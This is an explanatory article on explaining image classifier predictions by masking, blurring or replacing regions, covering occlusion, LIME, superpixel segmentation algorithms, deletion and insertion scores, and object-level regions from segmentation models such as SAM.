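# Explaining image classifiers by masking, blurring or replacing superpixels and objects

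## How changing part of an image explains a prediction

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "Labrador" or "electric guitar". Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from reading the parameters why a particular photo got a particular label. One way to investigate is to cover part of the picture, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. If the score for "Labrador" drops sharply when a grey patch hides the dog's head, the head mattered to that prediction. The basic form of this experiment needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works on any classifier that returns a score.

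People want such explanations because a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 people, 12 of whom mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After the same people saw which regions of the photos drove the predictions, 25 mentioned snow, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

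### What the classifier returns

For each class the network computes a number called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

Here z(c) is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes k. For one photo that Ribeiro and colleagues tried, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Each class has its own evidence in the picture, so an explanation always concerns one class. The class score is the classifier's output for that class, usually the probability.

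The effect of covering a region can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in probabilities or logits. In a classifier with two classes, the margin here is the logit of the first class minus the logit of the second. If covering a region cuts the margin from 5 to 3, the probability of the first class falls from 0.993 to 0.953. If covering a region in another photo cuts the margin from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The loss of evidence is the same in both photos, but the probability falls about eleven times as much in the second.

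### Why regions and not single pixels

A photo at the common input size of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, and almost none of them has much effect on the prediction by itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a cat photo in which raising one pixel's red value from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. This test approximates the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a tiny change, but it gives little idea of what would happen if the cat's ear were missing. Blanking the pixel completely is hardly better, because its neighbours have nearly the same colour and the classifier loses almost no information. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes a version of this problem for a classifier that works on numerical summaries of small overlapping patches, and solves it by replacing whole summaries instead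 of pixels.

Changing many scattered pixels at once can destroy a prediction without hiding any part of the object, so it doesn't show which part mattered. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, changed the pixels of a tabby cat photo so faintly that a person can barely see the difference. The classifier had confidently recognised the cat in the original photo but no longer did so in the altered one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid masking pixels independently because of this problem, and also because an image with n pixels has 2^n possible on-off patterns.

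The usual unit is therefore a region, a set of pixels that the experimenter keeps or replaces as a whole. A region may be a grid square, a superpixel or an object segment. A superpixel is a patch of neighbouring pixels that an algorithm has grouped because their colours are similar. An object segment is meant to cover a whole object or a named part of one.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a photo shows a golden retriever next to its owner on a lawn, and the classifier gives "golden retriever" a score of 0.80. We can divide the photo into four regions of equal area and paint them grey one at a time. We can also paint everything grey except one region.

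| Region | Score with this region grey | Drop from 0.80 | Score with only this region left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Dog's body | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Lawn | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Owner | 0.86 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

The drops in the class score are already a simple explanation. Each drop is an attribution, a number that measures how much a region influenced the score. The head influenced it most, the body somewhat, and the lawn hardly at all.

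The owner's attribution is negative, since the score rises when the owner disappears. The class probabilities add up to 1, so if the owner's coat was evidence for some clothing class, hiding it lowers that class's probability and leaves more for the dog. The same effect appears with a real classifier in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, where Fong and Vedaldi (2017) altered a box around the back bumper of a truck and the truck's score rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

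The four drops add up to 0.70, but painting the whole photo grey takes the score from 0.80 to, say, 0.01, a fall of 0.79. The totals differ because the effect of hiding one region depends on which others are visible, and the difference can be much larger. If the photo contained a second retriever, hiding either dog might change the score very little, because the other would still be visible. Both dogs would then get attributions near zero, although the prediction depends entirely on dogs. Much of the later work on these methods addresses this problem by masking several regions at a time.

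### The five steps

Region-based methods differ a great deal in detail, but all of them go through the same procedure.

1. Divide the image into regions. Both the division and the algorithm that makes it go by the name of segmentation.
2. Choose which regions to mask. A mask is a map that gives each pixel or region a value m from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the original and 0 replaces it fully.
3. Put in the replacement, which may be a constant colour, noise, a blurred copy or generated content. If x is the original pixel value and r the replacement, the new value is m·x + (1 − m)·r. With x = 200, r = 128 and m = 0.25, that gives 146. The result is a perturbed image.
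4. Run the classifier on the perturbed image and record the class score.
5. Summarise the recorded scores, either as an attribution for every region or as one mask that picks out the regions that decide the prediction.

The middle three steps repeat, and the computation a method needs depends mostly on how many times they do. Four regions allow 16 combinations of kept and replaced. Fifty superpixels allow about 10^15, too many to try, so every method that masks regions together has to sample the combinations or search among them. Testing fifty regions one at a time takes only 51 runs, including one on the original photo. Ribeiro and colleagues, who sampled random combinations, needed around ten minutes on 2016 hardware to explain each prediction of the Inception network.

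Choosing what to put in place of the removed pixels is perhaps the most troublesome step. According to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), an ideal replacement would remove information without adding spurious structure, and would keep the picture close to ordinary image data. A grey square seems to fail because it adds four straight edges that were not in the photo.

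### From the grey square to learned masks

The idea is older than its use on photos. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed explaining any classifier's prediction by varying one input feature, such as a patient's age, and taking the difference between the original prediction and the average prediction over the variations. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers and called it occlusion. To test whether their network located the object in a picture or only used the surroundings, they slid a grey square across the image in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom, and recorded the output at each position. The scores form a heat map. For example, a 32-pixel square moving 16 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so it needs 169 runs of the network.

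In Zeiler and Fergus's picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A part of an image can therefore strongly activate a feature and still have little effect on the prediction. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model localises objects, though they printed only three such pictures.

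*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 variant by Zhou and colleagues that uses random pixel values instead of the uniform grey. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which masks random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi used an optimiser to find the smallest mask that suppresses the prediction, rather than fixing the regions in advance. Fixed regions are still in use. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies LIME to classifiers of document images and compares ways of segmenting the page.

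### Three choices behind every method

By 2020 there were so many methods of this kind that it was hard to see how they were related. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* that 26 of them, for images and other data, differ in only three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they study, and how they summarise each feature's influence. A feature here is any unit of the input, such as a region of a photo.

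Covert and colleagues consider removal complete only if the model gives the same output for any two photos that differ only in the removed regions. Painting a region grey meets this condition because the grey is the same whatever it covers. A blurred patch still depends on the original, so blurring does not meet the condition. In their example, a blurred mountain remains visible as a large shape.

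The behaviour being explained is usually the class score, but it can also be the model's error against the true label, and the two can disagree. If the dog in the example were really a Labrador, hiding its head might lower the score for "golden retriever" and raise the score for the correct breed. The head would then have a positive attribution for the prediction but a negative one for accuracy. The behaviour can also be activity inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five dog photos and measured how consistently the internal features changed, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. At layer 5, the scores were 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for random parts of the dog, but the difference nearly vanished at layer 7.

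The summary can be as simple as the drop after removing one region. If u(S) is the class score when only the regions in set S remain, and D is the set of all regions, the attribution of region i is

a(i) = u(D) − u(D without i)

which for the dog's head is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion uses this formula. Petsiuk and colleagues average the score over all random masks that keep a pixel, LIME uses the coefficients of its linear model, and Fong and Vedaldi return a single mask.

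In *Explaining by Removing*, a longer version of the work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) stress that any option on one dimension can be combined with any option on the others, and they built and compared more than 60 new combinations. Their scheme doesn't specify where the features come from. The columns are the obvious features in a table of patient data, but someone has to decide how to divide a photo into regions.

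The longer version also connects the practice to an old account of causal inference. Psychologists use the term "subtractive counterfactual" for imagining that an event didn't happen in order to judge its effect, and John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" rests on the same reasoning. Here, the effect being explained is the model's output. For example, snow causes one badly trained classifier to output the label "wolf", but this isn't evidence about where wolves live.

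### Destroying a prediction and sustaining it

Covering a region tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, while keeping only that region, as in the last column of the table, tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests show that the retriever's head matters, since the score falls to 0.25 without it and is still 0.72 with only the head visible. The two tests can also give different results. If the photo contains two retrievers, either dog is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If a classifier recognises "dog sled" only when the image contains both dogs and a sled, each is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

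Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest destroying region as the smallest part of the image whose removal prevents a confident classification, and the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part that allows one by itself. Fong and Vedaldi call the searches for these regions the deletion game and the preservation game, respectively. Dabkowski and Gal show both regions for a picture of several seals. The sufficient region is tiny and includes part of one seal's face, with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise anything in it, yet the classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence from all the seals. Someone who saw only the sufficient region might think the classifier had missed most of the seals, so a map like this is hard to interpret without knowing which region it shows.

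### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues used the same two tests to grade explanations. For the deletion score, they remove regions in order of attribution, highest first, plot the class score against the fraction of the image removed, and take the area under the curve. A low area is good because it means that the prediction depended on the regions ranked highest. In the dog photo, the order is head, body, lawn, owner, and the curve might run 0.80, 0.25, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, with an area of about 0.18. The opposite order might give 0.80, 0.86, 0.84, 0.72, 0.01 and an area of about 0.71, which would indicate a bad ranking. For the insertion score, they start with the whole image replaced and restore the regions, highest attribution first, so a high area is good. If both tests used the same grey, inserting regions in one order would give the deletion curve of the opposite order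 in reverse, so the good ranking would score 0.71 on insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues instead use a constant colour for deletion and a heavily blurred copy of the image for insertion, so both scores depend partly on how the classifier responds to the replacement itself.

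## Dividing the image into superpixels or grid squares

The attributions and scores described so far require an image that is already divided into regions, such as the head, body, lawn and owner in the retriever example. For a real photo, an algorithm normally draws the regions before the classifier runs on any perturbed image. The common algorithms use only pixel colours and positions, so they would divide the photo the same way whether the classifier recognises dogs or types of grass.

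### A plain grid

A grid divides the image into equal squares regardless of content. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 squares if each side is 32 pixels, or 196 if each side is 16. The user controls the number and size of the squares exactly, and every photo is divided the same way, but the boundaries fall in arbitrary places. One square may contain half an ear and some lawn, and moving the grid by half a square can put the whole ear into one region.

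### SLIC

*SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011) introduced simple linear iterative clustering, or SLIC, which starts from a grid and moves the boundaries to follow colours. It is a form of k-means, a standard procedure that repeatedly assigns points to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. Each pixel is a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour in CIELAB, a system in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

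1. Place k centres on a grid with spacing S = √(N/k), where N is the number of pixels. With 224 by 224 pixels and k = 49, S is 32.
2. Move each centre to the place within the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels where colour changes least, so that it doesn't start on an edge.
3. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, considering only centres whose surrounding window of 2S by 2S pixels includes it.
4. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, then return to step 3. Ten rounds were enough for most images.
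5. Attach any stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel.

The distance in step 3 combines the colour distance dc and the distance in the image ds:

D = √(dc² + (ds/S)² · m²)

The compactness m sets how much position counts relative to colour. Suppose a pixel lies 8 pixels from centre A and 24 from centre B, but its colour differs by 15 from A's and by only 3 from B's. With S = 32 and the default m of 10, the combined distances are 15.2 to A and 8.1 to B, so the pixel joins B. With m = 40, they are 18.0 and 30.1, so it joins A. High values of m therefore give almost square superpixels that cut across objects, while low values give ragged ones that follow edges closely.

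### Quickshift

LIME uses quickshift by default, an algorithm that Vedaldi and Soatto (2008) proposed in *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking*. It has no centres to place. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes how it works in scikit-image, a widely used Python library. The algorithm first computes a density for every pixel i:

P(i) = Σ exp(−d(i,j)² / (2h²))

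The sum runs over the pixels j near i, d is the distance in the same five coordinates, and h is the kernel size, 5 by default. A pixel has a high density if many nearby pixels have similar colours. Quickshift then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density and removes every link longer than a maximum distance, 10 by default. Pixels that are still connected form a superpixel.

For example, suppose a row of six pixels has three blue ones followed by three green ones, with densities 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 and 3. The colour distance between the blue and the green is 12. Within each colour, the outer two pixels link to the middle one. The only pixel denser than the middle blue one is the middle green one, so the middle blue pixel links to it. They are three steps apart in the image and 12 apart in colour, a combined distance of 12.4. The default maximum of 10 removes this link and leaves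 two superpixels. A maximum of 15 would keep it and merge all six pixels.

Neither setting fixes the number of regions. In a flat area such as a clear sky, the densities are almost equal, so tiny noise determines where the peaks are, and quickshift finds far too many. Garreau shows a nearly uniform rectangle that quickshift splits into 56 superpixels at its default settings. Garreau also proved for a simplified version of the algorithm that a flat area contains about one density peak per π·M² pixels, where M is the maximum distance, if M is at most three times the kernel size. With M = 10, a patch of sky measuring 224 by 100 pixels would break into about 71 pieces.

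The right settings also depend on the size of the image. Garreau divided a half-size copy of a photo into 20 superpixels, with no maximum distance. The same settings gave 87 on the full-size photo, and doubling the kernel size reduced the number to 19. In theory, doubling both the kernel size and the maximum distance divides the count by four, but on 748 photos with large plain areas, doubling the defaults divided it by about 14. A user who changes the resolution therefore has to count the superpixels again.

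### Felzenszwalb's graph merging

In 2004 Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, in *Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation*, took the opposite route and built regions up from single pixels. Their algorithm links neighbouring pixels and gives each link a weight equal to the difference between the two colours. It then goes through the links from the smallest weight to the largest, and at each one decides whether to merge the two regions that the link joins. Regions A and B merge if

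Dif(A,B) ≤ min(Int(A) + K/|A|, Int(B) + K/|B|)

Dif is the smallest weight of any link between the two regions, and |A| is the number of pixels in A. Int(A) is A's internal difference, the largest weight among the links that connect all of A's pixels with the lowest total weight. The difference across a boundary therefore has to be large relative to the variation within the regions, so a fence can stay separate from a smooth wall while rough grass still forms one region.

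The scale K makes small regions easier to merge. Suppose region A has 400 pixels and an internal difference of 6, region B has 50 pixels and an internal difference of 4, and the difference between them is 10. With K = 500, the limits are 7.25 for A and 14 for B, so the regions stay separate because 10 exceeds A's limit. With K = 2,000, the limits are 11 and 44, so the regions merge. The software also smooths the image beforehand and merges regions below a minimum size into neighboring regions. The sample settings on Felzenszwalb's code page, *Graph Based Image Segmentation*, include a K of 500 and a minimum size of 50 pixels.

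### Settings and what goes wrong

| Method | Number of regions | Other settings | Common trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Exact, from the side of a square | Position of the grid | Boundaries cut through objects |
| SLIC | Approximate, from k | Compactness m | High m cuts across objects, low m gives ragged shapes |
| Quickshift | Indirect, from kernel size and maximum distance | Weight of colour against position | Plain areas shatter |
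| Felzenszwalb | Indirect, from K and the minimum size | Smoothing | A few huge regions next to tiny ones |

Reasonable-looking settings can produce very different numbers of regions. In scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, one photo of an astronaut becomes 194 regions with Felzenszwalb's method, 196 with SLIC (although the code requests 250), and 695 with quickshift.

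Regions of very unequal size cause a further problem for LIME, which weights each perturbed image by how much of the original it keeps. The usual calculation counts regions regardless of size, so hiding the whole sky counts the same as hiding a button. VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation*, a guide to one Python version of LIME, warns against using this calculation with Felzenszwalb's regions and recommends measuring distances on the images themselves. Noise in a photo can also change the sizes of the superpixels so much that LIME marks different areas as relevant, according to *LIMEcraft* (2021).

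Achanta and colleagues compared the algorithms' boundaries with outlines people had drawn on 300 photos. At about 500 superpixels per photo, 84% of the human outlines lay within two pixels of a boundary from Felzenszwalb's method, against 82% for SLIC and 79% for quickshift. These differences are small, and explanations usually use far fewer superpixels. More importantly, the boundaries people draw may not separate the parts of the image the classifier uses from the parts it doesn't.

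### What the division decides

An explanation can assign influence only to the regions the image was divided into. Suppose a coarse division of the retriever photo had put the dog's head and the owner in one region, and covering that region lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.30, giving an attribution of 0.50. When they were covered separately, the head had an attribution of 0.55 and the owner −0.06. The coarse map would therefore show the owner as evidence for the dog, even though covering the owner raises the score.

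Regions that are too small can hide each other's influence, as the two retrievers did. If the head is cut into twelve pieces, covering any one might lower the score by only 0.01. The twelve drops would total 0.12, but covering the whole head lowers the score by 0.55. LIME covers many pieces at a time, but its coefficients also shrink when one shape is split across several regions.

The division also sets how many coefficients LIME has to estimate, since its linear model has one per region, plus a constant. LIME estimates them from 1,000 perturbed images by default. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) puts the usual number of superpixels at about 100, which leaves about ten images per coefficient. The paper also proves an upper bound on the number of images needed for the coefficients to settle near fixed values. This bound grows with the seventh power of the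 number of regions, so doubling the regions multiplies it by 128. The bound is very loose, since for 100 regions the seventh power alone is 10^14, but it shows why a finer division needs more runs of the classifier.

### Early evidence from blood smears

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tested how much the choice of superpixel algorithm matters. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, to detect malaria parasites in pictures of blood cells, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on test images. They chose 100 pictures of infected cells that each contained one visible sign of infection, and marked the sign by hand. For the 85 pictures that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's top region with the marked area using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they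 cover. The coefficient is 1 when the shapes match perfectly.

| Algorithm | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

Compact watershed treats a map of edge strength as a landscape and floods it from chosen starting points until the pools meet.

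The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except default quickshift to maximise this overlap, and tuning alone closed four-fifths of the gap between default quickshift and the winner. An ordinary user has no hand-marked images to tune on. The sign of infection is also a small, compact spot, which suits algorithms that make small, compact regions, and Schallner and colleagues expect compact watershed to do worse on large, uneven features. Finally, the overlap measures agreement with a person, so a correct explanation would have scored badly if the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the slide.

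### Region size on ordinary photos

On everyday photos, the choice between quickshift and SLIC seems to matter much less. In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues ran LIME on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and measured deletion scores, where lower is better. LIME scored 0.105 with its default quickshift and 0.107 with 50 SLIC regions for the network VGG16, and 0.125 and 0.126 respectively for ResNet-50.

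Hartley and colleagues achieved a larger improvement by giving SLIC a map of how strongly each pixel affects the network, computed from gradients, instead of the pixel colours. With the resulting regions, LIME's deletion scores fell to 0.082 and 0.099. This supports the suspicion that colour boundaries often miss the boundaries that matter to the classifier. The method needs access to the inside of the network, which LIME otherwise doesn't.

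Hartley and colleagues' own method, SWAG, averages the gradient map within each superpixel, and they used it to study the effect of the number of superpixels. More superpixels gave better deletion scores throughout, but beyond 200 to 300 the maps became worse at locating the object in the photo. SWAG computes its gradients once for all pixels, so small regions don't make its estimates noisier, as they do with LIME, and LIME's best number is therefore probably lower. In one of their tests, on dog breeds with ResNet-50, LIME beat basic SWAG by 0.107 to 0.123. They suggest that LIME's superpixels better matched a dog's whole head, while SWAG concentrated on the eyes and mouth.

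### Scanned documents

Superpixels are harder to use on pages of text, which are mostly white with small dark marks and whose meaning depends on layout. For *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses. They painted the hidden regions black and varied the number of perturbed images from 100 to 8,000.

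Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tried the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a plain 4 by 4 grid, and combinations of the two, with grid squares filling the space between text boxes. They repeated each explanation with new random masks and compared the order of the regions using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The surrogate fit R² is the share of the variation in the class score that the linear model reproduces.

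| Division | Agreement between runs | Surrogate fit (R²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
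| Text boxes, rest in 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes, rest in 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, rest in 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes, rest in 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did best on both insertion and deletion, and quickshift's explanations changed most from run to run. But runs agree more easily when there are fewer regions. With 1,000 perturbed images, a 4 by 4 grid has about 60 images per region, while a division into 300 regions has about three. When a page is divided into hundreds of regions, many are blank paper with almost no influence, so chance decides their order, and these random changes lower Spearman's measure of agreement. The last four rows all use the same text boxes, yet agreement falls steadily as the grid gets finer, and from 10 by 10 onwards it is below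 SLIC's. The comparison therefore partly reflects the number of regions, and a fairer test of text boxes against superpixels would give both about the same number.

The insertion and deletion scores are more informative together. If both tests use the same black, quickshift's insertion score of 0.080 is also its score for deleting segments in the reverse of LIME's order. Deleting them in LIME's order scored 0.073. The order made almost no difference, so quickshift's low deletion score isn't evidence of a good explanation. Black fragments scattered anywhere on these pages probably destroy the prediction. With text boxes only, the two scores differ widely, at 0.031 and 0.764.

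An explanation can be repeatable and fit well but still rank the regions badly. The division with a single region for everything between the boxes has the best surrogate fit and good agreement, but its deletion score of 0.359 is worse than the 0.179 for the reverse order. The huge background region may distort these scores, though, because deleting it changes most of the page in a single step.

### Finding a hidden shortcut

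Many RVL-CDIP documents carry printed identification codes that differ between categories, and earlier studies found that classifiers use them as a shortcut. Saifullah and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the codes affect 25% to 50% of predictions and reported that standard LIME fails to reveal the problem. Telnoff and colleagues tested on 60 documents whether dividing the image differently would reveal it. When the regions were text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 documents. When they were SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15. Someone reading only the top five would have missed it on the other 10, where its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71st.

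Telnoff and colleagues attribute the failure to superpixels that merge the code with the surrounding background. That can't be the whole reason, because a superpixel containing the entire code hides it as completely as a tight box does. It seems more likely that the boundaries often cut the code into several pieces, each with a small coefficient, and that noise from the many other regions then lowers their ranking. The test is also biased because the 15 documents were selected using the text boxes, so it can't show how often SLIC would find a code that the text boxes miss.

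### Choosing a division in practice

The regions should be about as small as the smallest cue the classifier might be using. For a dog's head, a few dozen regions may be enough. For a watermark 15 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, 32-pixel squares are too coarse, since a square that covers the watermark would also cover a good deal of the scene. If the watermark is always in one corner, only that corner needs smaller squares. Splitting the four 32-pixel squares there into quarters gives 61 regions, compared with 196 if 16-pixel squares are used everywhere.

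It helps to check the superpixels before starting the slow explanation step, and the R version of LIME can display them at that point, according to R Documentation's *plot_superpixels*. If the sky is split into fragments, or one region covers both the object and its surroundings, the settings need to change. With more regions, LIME needs more perturbed images. A simple way to test whether there are enough is to repeat the explanation with new random masks and see whether the top regions stay the same.

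It also helps to repeat the explanation with a second division whose boundaries come from a different rule, such as a grid if the first used SLIC. Two quickshift divisions with different maximum distances are a weaker check, because the coarser one can join regions of the finer one and keep many of the same boundaries. If both maps highlight the same place, the result probably doesn't depend on where the boundaries fell. If they disagree, the user can cover only the disputed place and run the classifier again. For each of the ten documents where SLIC ranked the code low, covering only the code with a black rectangle would show how much the score depends on it.

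## Using whole objects and parts as regions

Superpixels have no names, so when LIME ranks one highest, someone still has to look at it and guess whether the ear, the brown fur or the strip of lawn along its edge made the difference. If each region follows an object or one of its parts, the explanation can be put into words, such as "this prediction depends on the dog's head".

An explanation that names an object or part, such as a retriever's head, can also be tested on other photos. An experimenter can take fifty photos of retrievers, cover the head in each and count how often the label changes, then do the same with the owner. This isn't possible with superpixels, because superpixel 37 in one photo has no counterpart in the next. People can also read what they expect into unnamed patches. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in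 which people looked at identical feature-based explanations and confidently found evidence for opposite conclusions. Naming the part narrows the possible interpretations, but a head could still matter for its shape or its colour.

A picture usually has few named parts, so a method can test every combination of them instead of sampling. *PCEvE* (2024), a method for networks that assess drawings of people, uses a detector to put boxes around parts such as the hair, eyes and nose. It then makes an image for every combination of parts and fills the missing ones with the drawing's average pixel value. A drawing with ten parts needs only 1,024 images.

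### Outlines drawn by people

Some datasets come with hand-drawn outlines. For other images, a user can draw them in *LIMEcraft*, a tool by Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek that also accepts a ready-made mask. The tool divides the areas inside and outside the outline into regions separately, so no region crosses the border. It suggests how many regions to use in each area to keep their sizes equal. If a skin lesion fills a tenth of the photo, 50 regions would mean 5 inside and 45 outside, but a user who wants more detail in the lesion can ask for 20 inside.

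The tool can also recolour, enlarge, move or remove the outlined area. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a photo of a mole, using a network that sorts skin lesions into seven types with 64.6% accuracy. The network gave the correct type a probability of 55%. After they changed the mole's colour, it gave 99.8% to a harmless keratosis. Enlarging the mole made melanoma the most probable class, and so did removing the hairs in the photo. This is one photo and a weak classifier, but a user who outlined only the mole would have missed the effect of the hairs.

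Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that people won't mark something they don't expect to matter or a lesion they fail to notice. Their study of 20 users doesn't address this limitation. The users rated the tool above LIME on every question and especially liked choosing their own regions, but they disagreed about whether editing the image made a model's weaknesses easier to find.

### Segmentation models

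Drawing outlines by hand takes time, so recent methods mostly use a segmentation foundation model, a large network that can outline objects in almost any picture. The best known is Segment Anything (SAM), from 2023. Given a point or a box, it returns masks for whatever is at that location. To segment a whole photo, software gives it a grid of points, typically 32 by 32.

SAM's masks have no labels, so a person has to look at a mask and name it, for example "the dog's head". *SAM 3* (2025) introduced a version that takes text prompts. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) describes it as taking a short phrase and returning a mask, along with a confidence that the object is in the image. An experimenter can therefore state a hypothesis first, for example that the prediction depends on the collar, and then get the region.

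Unlike SLIC's superpixels, the automatic masks can overlap and leave some pixels uncovered (*Region-Based Representations Revisited*, 2024). On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that SAM's automatic masks covered only 63% of the image. *Superpixel Anything* (2025) adds that the masks can have imprecise borders and miss parts of objects. The masks need processing before LIME can use them, because LIME needs every pixel to belong to exactly one region.

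Some methods avoid this work by running SAM last. *VALE* (2024) uses a Shapley-based method to find the point with the highest attribution, then uses SAM to outline the object around that point. It never covers the object to see how the score changes, although the resulting picture looks like an explanation in terms of objects.

### DSEG-LIME step by step

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024; revised September 2025) presents DSEG-LIME, a six-step method that turns SAM's masks into regions for LIME.

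1. Run SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points and collect all the masks.
2. Discard segments smaller than 500 pixels.
3. Arrange the rest in a tree, with whole objects above their parts.
4. Take the top level of the tree and give every pixel that no segment covers to the nearest segment.
5. Run LIME on these regions, with 256 perturbed images and each region's average colour as the replacement.
6. If the user wants more detail, add the parts of the highest-scoring objects as regions and run LIME again.

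To build the tree, the method measures how much of segment s2 lies inside segment s1:

overlap(s1, s2) = |s1 ∩ s2| / |s2|

Suppose the dog's segment has 12,000 pixels and the head's has 3,000, of which 2,940 lie inside the dog's. The overlap is 2,940/3,000 = 0.98 with the dog as s1 and 2,940/12,000 = 0.245 with the head as s1. With a threshold of 0.9, the head becomes a part of the dog, but not the reverse.

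Knab and colleagues compared SAM's segments with four superpixel algorithms on 100 images, 97 real and three from an image generator. SAM produced about 21 segments per image, and they tuned the other algorithms to produce similar numbers. Each explanation consisted of at most three regions with unusually high coefficients. They counted how often the network kept its label when only these regions were visible, and how often it changed its label when they were missing. The table compares the results for SAM and SLIC, using standard LIME on four networks.

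| Network | Label kept, SAM | Label kept, SLIC | Label changed, SAM | Label changed, SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 77 | 74 | 72 | 39 |
| ResNet-101 | 48 | 42 | 56 | 40 |
| ViT-384 | 37 | 27 | 82 | 74 |
| ConvNeXt | 46 | 43 | 67 | 64 |

The most striking result was on EfficientNetB4, where removing the explanation changed the label on 72 images with SAM and on 33 to 44 with the superpixel algorithms. The limit of three regions probably explains much of this gap. With 21 regions, three average ones cover about 14% of the image. If a dog fills 30% of the image, removing three superpixels leaves about half the dog visible, while removing one object segment hides it completely. So the test partly measures whether the object fits into three regions. When only the explanation was visible, SAM's advantage was small, and the watershed algorithm did slightly better than SAM, with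 79 images. On ConvNeXt, SAM led SLIC by only three images on each test.

On the scanned documents, divisions with fewer regions gave more stable explanations. With the number of regions matched, Knab and colleagues explained each image 16 times, and the coefficients had an average standard deviation of 0.010 with SAM and 0.011 or 0.012 with the other algorithms. These values are almost the same, which suggests that much of the instability on documents came from the number of regions.

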